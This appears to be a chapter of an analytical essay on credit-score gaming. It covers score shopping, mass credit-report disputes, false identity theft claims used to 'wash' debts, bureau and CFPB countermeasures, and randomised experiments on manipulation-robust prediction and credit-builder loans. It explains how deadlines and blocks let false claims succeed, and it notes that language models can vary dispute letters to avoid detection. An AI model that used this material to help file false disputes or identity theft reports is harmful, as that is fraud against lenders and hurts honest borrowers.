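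At first, lenders had to take 20 points off a VantageScore before looking up the price, which limited the gains (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*). From October 2026, the two companies priced both scores on one grid with no deduction. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, has described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Such a borrower would have been priced at 688 with the deduction and is now priced at 708.

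VantageScore's share of the loans that the two companies packaged for investors rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to company figures in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The company had put its share at nearly 8% in August, so the monthly figures are either volatile or not quite comparable. The timing suggests that price matters to lenders, but VantageScore had become available to all lenders only weeks earlier, which would also have raised its share. One loan originator told Once that people like her, with long and full credit files, score lower on VantageScore than on Classic FICO, and a lender can keep using FICO for them.

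Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could estimate how often lenders shop for scores by obtaining the unused score for a sample of recent loans. If lenders shop, the score they submit will be the higher one nearly every time. If they choose a model for its accuracy or convenience, the submitted score should be the higher one only about as often as that model usually scores higher. The check will matter more from December 2027, when the first FICO 10T loans are expected and Classic FICO is still in use, because lenders will have a third score to choose from. In the example above, a third independent score raises the average submitted score from 710 to 715. The increase would be smaller with real scores, which draw on the same credit files and tend to make similar errors.

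## Dispute and complaint records, from credit repair to false identity theft claims

Rented accounts and score shopping leave a borrower's bad debts in the credit file, where a better formula can still count them. Deleting a debt from the file prevents any formula from counting it. Payment history has the largest weight in a FICO score, so people with serious missed payments gain a lot if those records are deleted. According to SentiLink's *Credit Washing Webinar Rewind* (2021), a score can rise by 200 to 300 points after a false claim of identity theft. The company gave no data for the figure, which probably describes the best cases. By comparison, the ideal rented account in Avery and colleagues' study added only about 35 points on average.

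### Thirty days to answer

The oldest way to remove an entry is to dispute it. According to NCLC's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, the bureau usually reduces the dispute to a two- or three-digit code, sends it to the furnisher and accepts whatever the furnisher replies, even if the consumer has a court judgment that settles the matter. If the furnisher doesn't reply within the usual 30 days, the bureau has to delete the entry.

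The outcome therefore depends mostly on the furnisher. An honest consumer's dispute fails if the furnisher repeats its mistake, while a false dispute can succeed simply because the furnisher doesn't reply in time. If a debt collector misses the deadline for 5% of disputes, one false dispute has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten disputes and 64% with 20. A bureau may reject a dispute as frivolous, so the sender has to vary the grounds, and a furnisher that later confirms the debt can get it put back. Mass disputes also make missed deadlines more likely because they take up the time of the staff who answer them. In 2021, according to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items, or about 890 items per worker per working day. TransUnion says it has added staff since.

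In *CBE Group v. Lexington Law Firm* (2021), the federal appeals judge Carl Stewart described a business built on disputes sent in its clients' names. Between 2015 and 2018 the debt collector CBE Group received 120,716 letters, more than 80 a day, that seemed to come from individual debtors. Lexington Law, a firm that sold credit repair, had sent them all. It used templates from its vendor, Progrexion, added digital copies of its clients' signatures and mailed the letters from the clients' home states. Both companies accepted in court that they meant recipients to treat each letter as the consumer's own.

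Lexington disguised its letters as its clients' own because courts had held that a credit bureau must investigate a dispute that comes directly from a consumer but may ignore one from a credit repair company. CBE sued for fraud, and a jury awarded it about $513,000 for its costs and $1.86 million in punitive damages. The award for costs works out to a little over $4 a letter, a rough guide to what it costs to answer one. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court agreed. The judges reasoned that Lexington had not lied, because its clients had signed contracts letting it write in their names, and had not misled CBE, which had suspected the letters since 2010. They didn't have to decide how many of the disputed debts were real.

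### What the law says about sellers

Congress had regulated firms like Lexington in the Credit Repair Organizations Act of 1996. The Act forbids them to take payment before they have done the work, and gives customers a written contract and three days to cancel. It also forbids anyone to make misleading statements to a bureau about a consumer's credit, or to advise a consumer to make them. Under a stricter federal rule, firms that sell by telephone can't charge until they show that the promised results have lasted six months, so they couldn't charge for a deletion that the furnisher reverses a few weeks later.

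In the largest case under these rules, a federal court ruled in March 2023 that Lexington Law, CreditRepair.com and related companies had broken the telemarketing rule by charging in advance. According to the CFPB, which brought the case, the companies had sold to more than 4 million customers by telephone and had revenues of about $388 million in 2022. The settlement that August imposed a judgment of $2.7 billion, civil penalties of more than $64 million and a ten-year ban on selling credit repair by telephone. In the CFPB (2023) order, the defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegation about advance fees. They filed for bankruptcy, closed about 80% of the business and laid off about 900 people.

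The companies could not pay, so the CFPB partly refunded 4.3 million customers from a fund of penalties collected from other lawbreakers. The refunds totaled $1.8 billion, or about $420 each. The ruling concerned fees and did not address whether the disputes were true. Complaints to the CFPB about credit reports kept rising after the biggest sellers closed, roughly doubling in each of the next two years. These complaints are a different measure from Lexington's letters, which went to furnishers. Anyone can now get the same service from a free video or a chatbot.

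### Four days to hide a debt

Identity theft victims need a faster remedy than an ordinary dispute, since they can lose a flat or a job over a thief's unpaid loan while a bureau investigates. Under a law Congress passed in 2003, a person who sends a bureau proof of identity, an official identity theft report and a list of the debts the thief ran up can have those debts blocked within four business days. The bureau may refuse or lift the block if it finds misrepresentation, but Nawrocki (2025) notes in *As Credit Washing Surges, TransUnion Fights Back* that proving this in so short a time is not always feasible.

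Identity theft victims used to have to go to the police for an official report. On 27 April 2017 the FTC announced that in most cases they could instead fill out a form on its website, IdentityTheft.gov. In *Most ID theft victims don't need a police report*, the FTC lawyer Gressin (2017) explained that the form counts as a report to a federal law enforcement agency and that lying on it is a crime. The FTC wanted victims to recover sooner and local police to have more time for public safety. In terms of the basic game, the change made claims easier to file for everyone, honest or not, and left the reward unchanged. The criminal penalty remained, but it deters only people who expect someone to check.

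Lenders say false claims then rose sharply. In BAI Banking Strategies' *The "credit washing" mess and how banks can avoid it*, Jason Kratovil of SentiLink compares the rise after 2017 to a hockey stick. *'Credit washing' scams harm lenders and honest borrowers*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says banks reported a 50% rise in fraud and identity theft claims after the change, and some now receive 1,000 to 2,000 disputes a month. It also gives an unexplained estimate that more than 95% of them are due to credit washing.

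Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the claim that the FTC caused the problem. If a bank that used to receive 100 claims a month now receives 150, and 95% of those are false, only seven or eight are genuine. Unless genuine claims have fallen sharply, more than 90 of the original 100 must also have been false, even though claimants then needed a police report. Either washing was already widespread before 2017 or the 95% figure is too high.

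Better evidence comes from the FTC Office of Inspector General, which had no product to sell. Its *FY 2021 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2021) named fraudulent identity theft complaints as one of the agency's five main problems. A passage reproduced by the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents the bureaus, refers to an FTC analysis of complaints from the first half of 2021. It found patterns suggesting fraudulent use of the website, which put the credibility of many complaints in doubt. The inspector general listed several motives, including avoiding payment for purchases and selling bogus credit repair.

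The FTC's cases show how the second motive works. In March 2022 the agency stopped a Texas firm that charged $1,500 upfront and then allegedly filed false identity theft reports, typically without telling its customers, according to Goodwin's *FTC Stops Alleged Credit Repair Scheme that Filed False Identify Theft Complaints* (2022). Two months later the FTC sued the operators of The Credit Game over similar reports, and they eventually faced a lifetime ban from the industry. In August 2026 a court temporarily halted Credit Glory, which had collected nearly $200 million since 2016, Kantra (2026) reports. Its telemarketers allegedly posed as debt collectors, disputed legitimate debts and sometimes filed identity theft reports in customers' names. Such reports exposed customers to the consequences of false statements they didn't know about.

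Lassen News' *FTC stops sprawling credit repair scheme that scammed consumers* reports the FTC's allegation that none of this improved the scores of Credit Glory's customers. That is hard to reconcile with the 200- to 300-point gains SentiLink reports, unless the two describe different people. The FTC hears from customers whose seller failed them, while SentiLink, a vendor, studies files in which the deletion worked. If a $1,500 fee bought 200 points or more, each point would cost $7.50 or less, compared with $29 to $57 for an average buyer of a rented account. People who file the form themselves pay no fee.

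In December 2021 Congress created a similar block for victims of human trafficking, whose traffickers may run up debts in their names. The CFPB's rules for it took effect the following July. People have made false claims for this block too. TransUnion's *What is credit washing?* reports that criminals submit fraudulent documents to claim coercion. The bureaus don't pass these blocks on to one another, so a debt blocked at one bureau can still appear at another.

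| Protection | What it spares a genuine victim | What it offers a false claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dispute (1970) | Having to prove an error to the firm that holds the records | Deletion if the furnisher doesn't answer |
| Identity theft block (2003) | Weeks of waiting with a thief's debts on file | Deletion before anyone has checked |
| FTC online report (2017) | A visit to the police | A free form, quick to repeat |
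| Trafficking block (2022) | Responsibility for debts run up under coercion | A block that other bureaus don't hear about |
| Complaint to the CFPB (2011) | Arguing alone with a bureau | One form that reaches up to four companies |

### Why the next lender can't see it

Suppose Ruth, the car buyer, also stopped paying a third card, and the bank wrote off $3,000. She then claims that a thief opened the account. The bank may know this is false, because it has her application and years of her purchases, but refusing to lend to her again protects only the bank. The car lender sees a file with no charge-off. Kratovil describes a cycle in which a borrower washes one debt, borrows elsewhere, defaults and washes again.

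He also describes a version in which the fraudster invents a person, builds up a credit history for them with authorised user tradelines, borrows to the limit and stops paying. The fraudster then reports that the invented person has suffered identity theft. The law treats rented accounts and false claims separately, but this fraud uses both.

A credit bureau has a better view than any one lender, because "deletion" is usually the wrong word. TransUnion says that it never deletes credit data. It suppresses an entry, which hides it from lenders but keeps it in the bureau's systems, and TransUnion can therefore follow what happens to people after an entry disappears. Its counts are the best available measure of the spread:

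| What TransUnion counted | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressions that consumers started by claiming identity theft or fraud | +272% | One year |
| Charge-offs suppressed at consumers' request | +504% | January 2024 to August 2025 |
| Suppressions for human trafficking | +9,221% | December 2023 to December 2024 |
| Charge-offs suppressed by lenders | +148% | Three years to the first half of 2025 |

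The first figure comes from TransUnion's *The Dirt on Credit Washing* and the others from its explanation of the term. The percentages look alarming partly because TransUnion doesn't give the starting counts. A rise of 9,221% could mean that trafficking suppressions rose from 10 to 932, but nobody outside the company knows whether they did. TransUnion gives a count only for lenders, which suppressed over 10 million charged-off accounts in the first half of 2025.

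Lenders start 97% of charge-off suppressions, according to TransUnion. If that share held in the first half of 2025, lenders started about 10 million suppressions and consumers only about 300,000. Some lenders suppress a charge-off as an incentive to settle the debt, which helps them collect but leaves the next lender uninformed. But TransUnion also attributes disputes that ran out of time to lenders, so an unknown part of the 97% began with a consumer's dispute, true or false.

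The debts are mostly small. In FF News' *TransUnion Responds to Growing Challenge of Credit Washing*, TransUnion estimates that suppressions for atypical reasons affected 5% of US consumers in 2025 and erased $10 billion of debt. If lenders kept up their pace for the whole year, that is about $500 an account. Lenders are harmed later, by the loans that a cleaner file makes possible.

### Six per cent against 26

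TransUnion reports that 26% of new accounts went bad early when the borrower had a suppressed charge-off, compared with 6% for people with clean files. The rate was 31% after suppressions for identity theft. The average loss on a car loan that went bad was $22,000, so a lender would lose about $4,400 more per loan at a 26% rate than at 6%.

The gap is far wider than the gap of under two percentage points that Butler and colleagues found for borrowed histories at equal scores. Removing charge-offs from a file hides its most relevant fact from the lender. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because TransUnion compared people who had a charge-off with people who had none. People whose charge-offs are still visible would also default more often than people with clean files, and lenders would have charged them for that risk. Measuring how far suppression inflates scores requires comparing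 people with equal scores. TransUnion makes one such comparison, without figures, and reports that credit washers with super prime scores, the highest band, behave like near-prime borrowers.

The default rates also don't show how many claims are false. TransUnion describes the 31% group as people who falsely claimed identity theft, but if the bureau could tell false claims from true ones, it would not have granted the false ones. Suppose real victims in the group default at the ordinary 6%. The group's 31% average could then mean that a fifth of the claims are genuine and false claimants default at about 37%, or that half are genuine and false claimants default at 56%.

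TransUnion has a reason to present the problem as large, since it sells a remedy. Its Credit Washing Solution, launched in November 2025, flags unexpected falls in a person's recorded charge-offs and loan applications. It also includes a score that predicts default from past suppressions. Lenders can use the tools to send doubtful applicants to manual review, which does less harm than refusal if the suspicion is wrong. This design is sensible because it uses the one record that a false claimant can't alter.

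Real victims of identity theft appear in the same record. The law hides a thief's debt from lenders to protect the victim, but the new product shows lenders that something was hidden. TransUnion says that the tools are not "adverse actionable", meaning that a lender can't give their information as its reason for a refusal. Yet its suggestions to lenders include offering lower credit limits, charging higher interest rates, and leaving people with recent disputes out of marketing offers. Someone who got a genuine error removed could receive a worse offer and never find out why. TransUnion has published nothing on how often its tools flag such people.

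### Five million complaints

If a bureau ignores a consumer, the consumer can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and publishes how the company responded. Complaints about credit reporting rose from just over 150,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025, of which 5.1 million concerned the three big bureaus, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the monthly number rose nearly sevenfold between January 2023 and October 2025.

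These figures count complaints, not people. One form can send complaints about the same debt to three bureaus and the lender, which counts as four. If everyone who complained about a bureau had complained about all three, the 5.1 million complaints would come from 1.7 million submissions, and from fewer people than that, because some submit more than once. NCLC's figure of five million people is actually a count of complaints.

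Complaint totals are not counts of false claims either. If one consumer in 20 has a serious error on file, as the FTC's study found, about 12 million people may have a good reason to complain. In principle, every complaint in 2025 could have been honest. But errors can't have multiplied nearly 40 times in six years, so most of the increase must come from people finding it easier or more worthwhile to complain, whether or not their complaints were justified.

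In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB blamed the number of complaints on credit repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that act for consumers and new businesses that dispute accurate entries, but it didn't say how much each contributed. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, NCLC disagrees with this emphasis and attributes the numbers to widespread inaccuracies and bureaus that don't investigate. The complaint data aren't enough to settle the disagreement. The bureaus changed or deleted something in response to 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024, but each change could be either a corrected error or a successful false claim.

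Even the companies' own count of suspected fraud reflects one bureau's policy more than the amount of fraud. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud, and a single bureau accounted for over 90% of them. Consumers often complain to all three bureaus at once about the same thing, so the other two probably received many of the same complaints and answered them.

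Influencers have made the method common knowledge. The FTC has warned that some of them advise people to commit a crime by reporting debts they owe as identity theft. Kratovil found websites and popular YouTube channels that explain how to do it. The theory predicted this pattern for disclosure of the scoring formula, but here people are learning a weakness in the procedure, and they can remove a charge-off without knowing the formula.

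Nobody has published a count of disputes written by AI. CBE's staff recognised Lexington's letters by their similar wording, stamps and envelopes. A language model can word every letter differently at almost no cost, and online complaints have no stamps or envelopes to compare. Bureaus will probably have to rely instead on who sent a dispute and from where. The FTC may already do something similar with its own reports. Frank on Fraud's *FTC Investigator Uncovers Credit Washing Fraud* infers from court papers that the agency searches them for credit washers.

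### The 2026 controls

The CFPB has begun to check who is complaining. On 4 February 2026, a week after the bureaus' trade association, CDIA, wrote to the agency, it added warnings to its portal that tell people to dispute an error with the bureau first, according to ProPublica. It has since introduced two-factor authentication by email and mobile phone and told third parties to declare themselves, and it plans to check postal addresses. It is also considering a category that would let bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't disputed first. CDIA had asked for much of this, along with limits on complaints from one internet address, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*.

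The bureaus have a reasonable case, because a flood of copied complaints delays the real ones. A firm that files thousands of them can be wrong most of the time and still benefit. Joann Needleman, a lawyer who advises financial companies, says in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* that real disputes are "getting lost in the shuffle". Two-factor authentication seems a small inconvenience if it stops a stranger from complaining in someone else's name, as Credit Glory allegedly did on the FTC's site.

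In the same article, Dean Kaplan, a debt collector, argues that extra authentication will stop few frivolous complaints and many legitimate ones. A limit per phone number would hurt families who share a phone, and a limit per internet address would hurt people who complain from libraries, shelters and legal aid offices. A credit repair firm can buy more phone numbers. The requirement to dispute first is also weak because consumers and bureaus often disagree about whether a dispute took place. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, the consumer reported having already tried to resolve the problem with the company, but the CFPB has found that the companies' records differ.

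Checks of this kind are hard to get right. If a bank receives 1,500 claims a month and 95% are false, as the bankers estimate, a good filter might stop 90% of the false claims and wrongly stop 10% of the true ones. It would still let through about 142 false claims a month, more than twice the 68 or so true claims it let through, and it would turn away seven or eight real victims. A stricter filter would let through fewer false claims but turn away more victims.

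Some bureaus' treatment of honest complainants in 2025, before the new controls, suggests how strict they will be if nobody stops them. ProPublica analysed the CFPB's data and found that Experian had resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had halved by October. Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints, and TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented third-party complaints to another internal channel. Equifax's rate mostly held up, though it should have fallen too if a surge of false claims explained the change. In January 2025, days before a change of administration, Equifax had signed an order with the CFPB committing it to better investigations. The CFPB then stopped most enforcement, and its settlement talks with TransUnion ended.

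The comparison is strong evidence that oversight, or the lack of it, drove much of the fall. It doesn't prove that Equifax made better decisions, because a bureau that corrects more errors may also grant more false claims. Given Experian's rate, nearly all the 2.1 million changes in 2025 must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. Nobody has checked a sample of them to see which entries were true, and doing so would be more useful than any further count of complaints.

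The stricter approach can harm consumers with valid disputes, as it did Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado. Her former husband's $240,000 student loan appeared in her file and took about 85 points off her score. She disputed it twice, then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, although the loan's account manager had confirmed that she didn't owe it. When she sent another dispute by certified mail, TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the letter came from her. She sued in January 2026. Lexington's disguised letters had given the bureaus a reason to doubt that disputes came from consumers, and the courts had allowed them to ignore those that didn't. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a House subcommittee had found the bureaus' tests for third-party involvement too broad.

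Wrongful deletion can hurt honest people too. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that the bureaus had removed a mortgage he had paid for ten years and refused to restore it. Lenders then turned him down because his credit history was too short.

According to the theory section, detecting gaming directly should harm honest people less than a general tightening. That holds only if the detector is accurate, and here the detector was often a guess about who had written a letter. One of NCLC's proposals to the states avoids such guesses. It would require bureaus to match all nine digits of a Social Security number when they assign debts to people, instead of the seven they accept now. Fewer strangers' debts would then reach people's files, fewer people would have to dispute them, and false claimants would gain no new way to cheat. The change would hurt people whose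 lenders mistype a digit, since some of their accounts would go missing.

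## What randomised experiments show

Complaint counts and bureau records show what people did to their credit files, but not what the same people would have done without the chance to game. Randomised experiments provide that comparison because chance decides who gets a payment, a loan or information. Researchers could not randomly assign people to make false identity theft claims, but three experiments have tested milder versions of the problem. In Kenya, economists paid people to fool a model that tracked how they used their phones. In St Louis, a credit union pressed some of its members to take a loan meant to build a credit history. A US student lender told some of its borrowers that they could look up their FICO scores.

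### Paying people to fool a model

In 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had a small loan outstanding from an app that assesses applicants by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rules, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

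Financial regulations kept the three economists from lending to their research subjects, so they built an app that imitated a digital lender but paid out rewards instead of loans. They put it on the phones of 1,557 people recruited in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. In the last weeks of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if a model classified them from their phone use as, for example, high earners or intelligent. Sending fewer texts for a week doesn't change a person's income or intelligence, so anything people did to earn the reward was gaming. The economists note in an early draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), that their model leaves out productive responses, such as a student preparing for a test by learning the subject.

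### From the cost of faking to the weights

The economists wanted a rule that would still predict well after people adapted to it, so they needed to know how people normally behave and how hard each behaviour is to fake.

The app measured normal behaviour in weeks when participants earned the same amount whatever they did. In other weeks it offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent in the evening. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) The economists assumed that faking gets harder the more of it a person does:

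effort cost = ½ × c × (extra actions)²

Here c measures how hard the behaviour is to fake. Someone who earns β cents per action will keep adding actions until the next one costs as much effort as it pays, which happens at

extra actions = β ÷ c

The value of c for outgoing texts was 0.035, so a reward of 1 cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls it was 0.48, and the same reward should produce only two extra calls. Receiving texts was almost as easy to fake as sending them, but increasing the number of people who sent them was more than 160 times as hard. Participants sometimes faked one behaviour by changing another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, for example, they also sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them.

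People also differ in how well they can game, so each person's response becomes g × β ÷ c, where g is that person's gaming ability. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found faking about 9% easier than the rest. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. A rule in actual use can't see anyone's g, so the method relies on the spread of abilities in the experiment. It then chooses the weights β and a constant α that bring this prediction as close as possible to the truth, on average:

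prediction = α + sum over behaviours of β × (normal behaviour + g × β ÷ c)

An ordinary method fits the same equation without the last term. With that term included, a weight sets both how much a behaviour counts and how much people will fake it.

Two people may behave identically when nobody pays them, but have gaming abilities of 1 and 2. If the rule pays 0.6 cents per text, they add about 17 and 34 texts, and the better gamer collects about 10 undeserved cents more. If it pays 0.6 cents per call, they add 1.25 and 2.5 calls, and the gap is less than one cent. The constant α can cancel the gain that everybody makes, but not the difference between the two people. This is Frankel and Kartik's argument about unequal gaming, with a measured cost for each behaviour instead of a single assumed one.

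The method therefore usually cuts the weight of behaviours that are cheap to fake, as it did in the rule for spotting high earners, who normally make more calls and send fewer texts than other people:

| Behaviour | Extra actions from a 1-cent reward | Ordinary weight (cents) | Adjusted weight (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 27 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 18 | 0 | −0.121 |
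| Calls made | 2 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The method can raise the weight on a behaviour if the people the lender wants to accept are also the ones who find it easy to fake, because faking is then informative. It can also keep inputs that are easy to game, whereas Fair Isaac planned in 2007 to drop authorised user accounts. In the economists' simulations, dropping the behaviours that were easiest to game made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because some of those behaviours carried useful information.

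### What happened when people saw the rule

The final stage compared the adjusted rules with rules from LASSO, a standard method that picks a few useful inputs and shrinks their weights. Random assignment determined which kind of rule each participant faced and whether they could see it. Some participants learned only the target and the reward, while others also saw the payment per call or text and had a calculator to try different amounts. The table gives the typical payment error in dollars, averaged over all targets.

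| Situation | Ordinary rules | Adjusted rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for faking | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed (the economists' forecast) | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Reward, rule disclosed (what happened) | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rules by 23%. Switching to adjusted rules and disclosing them raised error by only 9.3% compared with secret ordinary rules, or about 11% compared with secret adjusted rules. These figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 5.9 percentage points on the 23% and 4.2 on the 9.3%. The estimates have also changed between drafts. The 2020 draft reported losses of 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%. In every version the adjusted rules lost well under half as much as the ordinary ones, which is a safer finding than any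 single percentage. The *American Economic Review* now lists the paper as forthcoming.

Keeping the rule secret worked surprisingly well. Participants who knew the target but not the rule changed their behaviour, but only 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who could see it. It seems to be hard to look like a high earner without help. Similarly, FICO's survey found that most Americans were mistaken about whether a small card balance raises their score.

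That result probably overstates how well secrecy works, because the study gave people few ways to learn. Nobody received a secret challenge for a target whose rule they had already seen, and the rewarded guessing lasted only a few weeks. Credit applicants have years, along with simulators, forums and brokers who study the formula full time. The man with the 30 SIM cards resembles a broker more than an ordinary applicant.

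The forecast for ordinary rules was also far off. The economists expected disclosure to more than double the error, but it rose by about a quarter, so people gamed these rules much less than their measured costs implied. The model did well at ranking rules and at predicting the error of the adjusted ones, but a lender using it to assess an existing rule would have overestimated the effect of gaming.

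Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in their online appendix that they picked targets partly because the two methods produced clearly different rules for them, a criterion missing from their registered plan. This choice favours their method, and they acknowledge that it tends to select targets that are more sensitive to manipulation. Some participants had also left by the time of the important comparisons, with 970 of the 1,557 still active in early January 2020.

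The predictions were weak even before anyone gamed them, since phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income. Paying everyone the average would have been only about 1% less accurate than using the ordinary income rule. Once people could see that rule, its error rose by about 3%, which suggests that it had become slightly worse than paying everyone the average, although the comparison rests on only 90 weekly observations. FICO scores predict default much better than phone use predicted income, so gaming would have to do more damage before a lender would do better to ignore them.

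### Could a credit scorer use the method?

A scorer can't pay randomly chosen people to run up card debts or rent tradelines and see how they respond, but there may be cheaper ways to measure the cost of faking. The economists asked 171 people, including researchers and online survey workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The guesses correlated only loosely (0.30) with the measured costs. According to the appendix, a rule built on the guesses would still have closed about four-fifths of the predicted gap between the ordinary and adjusted income rules, but it would have made no real difference for the intelligence target.

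The economists also suggest using market prices, and credit gaming has many, such as the fees brokers charge for rented accounts. A scorer could reduce weights in line with these prices, but not for a payment history that someone has deleted.

The usual alternative is to refit the model whenever its performance drops. In simulations with the Kenyan data, repeated refitting nearly matched the adjusted method after about four rounds and then got worse. For the intelligence target, the refitted model was eventually less accurate than the original. Brown and colleagues described this instability in theory. However, the simulated people again respond exactly as the model assumes, and the real people gamed less than that.

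These findings carry over to credit only to a limited extent, because the app's payments rose smoothly with each call or text, while a loan decision often depends on a single cut-off. Someone nine points short of a better rate, as Ruth is, has a much stronger incentive to gain those points than the app gave participants to make one more call.

### Borrowing in order to have borrowed

Credit-builder loans are a legal way to buy a credit history directly. Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested the one offered by St. Louis Community Credit Union. The credit union puts $600 into a locked account, the member pays about $54 a month for a year, and the credit union releases $50 after each payment. The member pays $648 in total and gets $600 back. The $48 difference pays for a year of entries that look, in a credit file, exactly like those of an ordinary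 instalment loan.

Credit unions and community banks make most of these loans, though digital lenders now offer them too. Personal finance sites explain how to get one, and the CFPB funded the experiment.

In late 2014 and early 2015, researchers approached members in the credit union's branches and found 1,531 who were interested in the loan. They randomly assigned 789 of them to a group that could open one on the spot. Staff told the other 742 that they first had to take about 50 minutes of online lessons in personal finance. The credit union didn't enforce this, and only six people started the lessons, but the extra step put many people off. Within 18 months, 30% of the first group had taken the loan, compared with 12% of the second. Because the groups were random, any later difference in their credit files should come from the additional loans.

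There was no detectable difference in average scores. People who could open the loan immediately ended up with scores 1.9 points lower, with a standard error of 2.7, and were about as likely to have a score at all. The experiment measures the effect of the offer precisely, but the effect of the loan much less so, because only 18 in 100 people borrowed as a result of the offer. Dividing by that share gives an effect of about −10 points per additional borrower, with a plausible range from roughly −40 to +19. The experiment therefore rules out a large average gain from the loan, but not a modest one.

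The average also seems to combine gains and losses that cancel out. Burke and colleagues used machine learning to look for characteristics that separated the people who gained from those who lost, and the amount of instalment borrowing already on file stood out. After six months, being offered the loan had raised scores by 15 points among the third of people with the least such borrowing and lowered them by 17 points among the third with the most. At 18 months the method found no reliable differences.

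The direction of this pattern is more believable than its size. If these estimates, like the averages, are effects of the offer, they imply gains and losses of 80 to 95 points for each additional borrower. A recent student loan delinquency lowers scores by 38 points on average, according to FICO. A $54 monthly payment probably didn't lower them by more than twice as much, so the true gap between the groups is likely to be smaller.

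The harm came mainly through other debts. Among people who already had the most instalment borrowing, the offer led to more missed payments, and most of these seem to have been on their existing loans. Nearly two-thirds of the sample held less than $54 in their accounts at the credit union. The loan returns $50 almost immediately, but a person who is short of money in the week the payment is due may still have to choose which lender to pay late. On the credit-builder loan itself, 40% of users were more than 30 days late at least once. The credit union could then use the locked money to close the loan, but the late payment stayed on the borrower's file for seven years.

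### Does a bought history still predict anything?

Burke and colleagues found reason to think that the loan's entry in a credit file makes scores more accurate, though it ought to make them less accurate if people could buy a good payment record without becoming safer. In the group that could open the loan immediately, the people who did so saw their scores rise by 11 points more than those who didn't. The loan had no average effect, so they conclude that these borrowers were already improving, which makes the choice to open the loan a sign of improvement.

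The inference is uncertain, because the average effect of zero has the wide range worked out above, and the loan may have caused some of the 11-point difference. But the inference is consistent with the terms of the loan. A rented tradeline requires only a fee, so careful and careless buyers get the same entry. A credit-builder loan requires a year of payments, which are easier to keep up for someone whose finances are becoming more stable, and someone who fails to keep them up gets a bad entry. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, also titled *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, the loans made credit histories more precise and did not reduce the scores' predictive power.

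Bureaus lose some of this information because they file credit-builder loans under the same heading as car loans, so scoring formulas weight them like debts on which a lender had money at risk. Burke and colleagues recommend a separate category, which would let scorers estimate what these loans in particular predict about a borrower. This would be easier than sorting authorised user accounts, because a lender always knows when it has sold a credit-builder loan. Burke and colleagues also suggest that providers check for existing loans before selling this one, because it hurt people who already had other loans.

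### Boosts and tiny accounts

Other products offer a similar benefit with less effort. Experian Boost, launched in 2019, lets people link a bank account so that Experian can add their regular payments for things like phones, electricity and streaming services to its file. Experian adds payments made on time and leaves out missed ones. It has advertised an average gain of about 13 points, but that average covers only users whose scores went up.

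The payments that Boost adds are real, so nobody is lying, and they may help people whose files are nearly empty. But the information is one-sided, because people with something to hide won't use the service or won't gain from it. If everybody knew about Boost, a file without it would look suspicious. While only some people do, a boosted score partly measures who has heard of the product, which is again the muddling that Frankel and Kartik describe. Boost also changes only Experian's file, so a lender that uses another bureau's report doesn't see the change.

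Providers of some newer accounts report payments but lend almost nothing. For example, some offer a credit line that the customer can spend only in the provider's own online shop, for a small monthly fee. Suppose Ruth opens one with a limit of $2,500 and spends $10. Her reported debt rises from $4,800 to $4,810 and her total limit from $6,000 to $8,500, so her utilisation falls from 80% to 57%, even though she can't use the new credit to buy petrol. A formula is wrong to treat the new limit as a sign that another lender trusts her, because the provider has risked very little.

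The St Louis results suggest that such accounts should do less harm than credit-builder loans, since a payment of a few dollars is unlikely to make anyone miss another one. But they should also be a less useful signal, because almost anybody can complete them, while completing a credit-builder loan takes some stability. Scorers could limit the damage by counting these credit lines separately, if the firms that sell them have to identify them in their reports.

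### Showing borrowers their scores

The largest of the three experiments, reported in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021), was run with the student lender Sallie Mae and more than 400,000 of its borrowers. Randomly chosen borrowers received messages saying that they could see their FICO score, but were offered no new account or reward. These borrowers were less likely to fall behind on their payments afterwards, and their scores rose.

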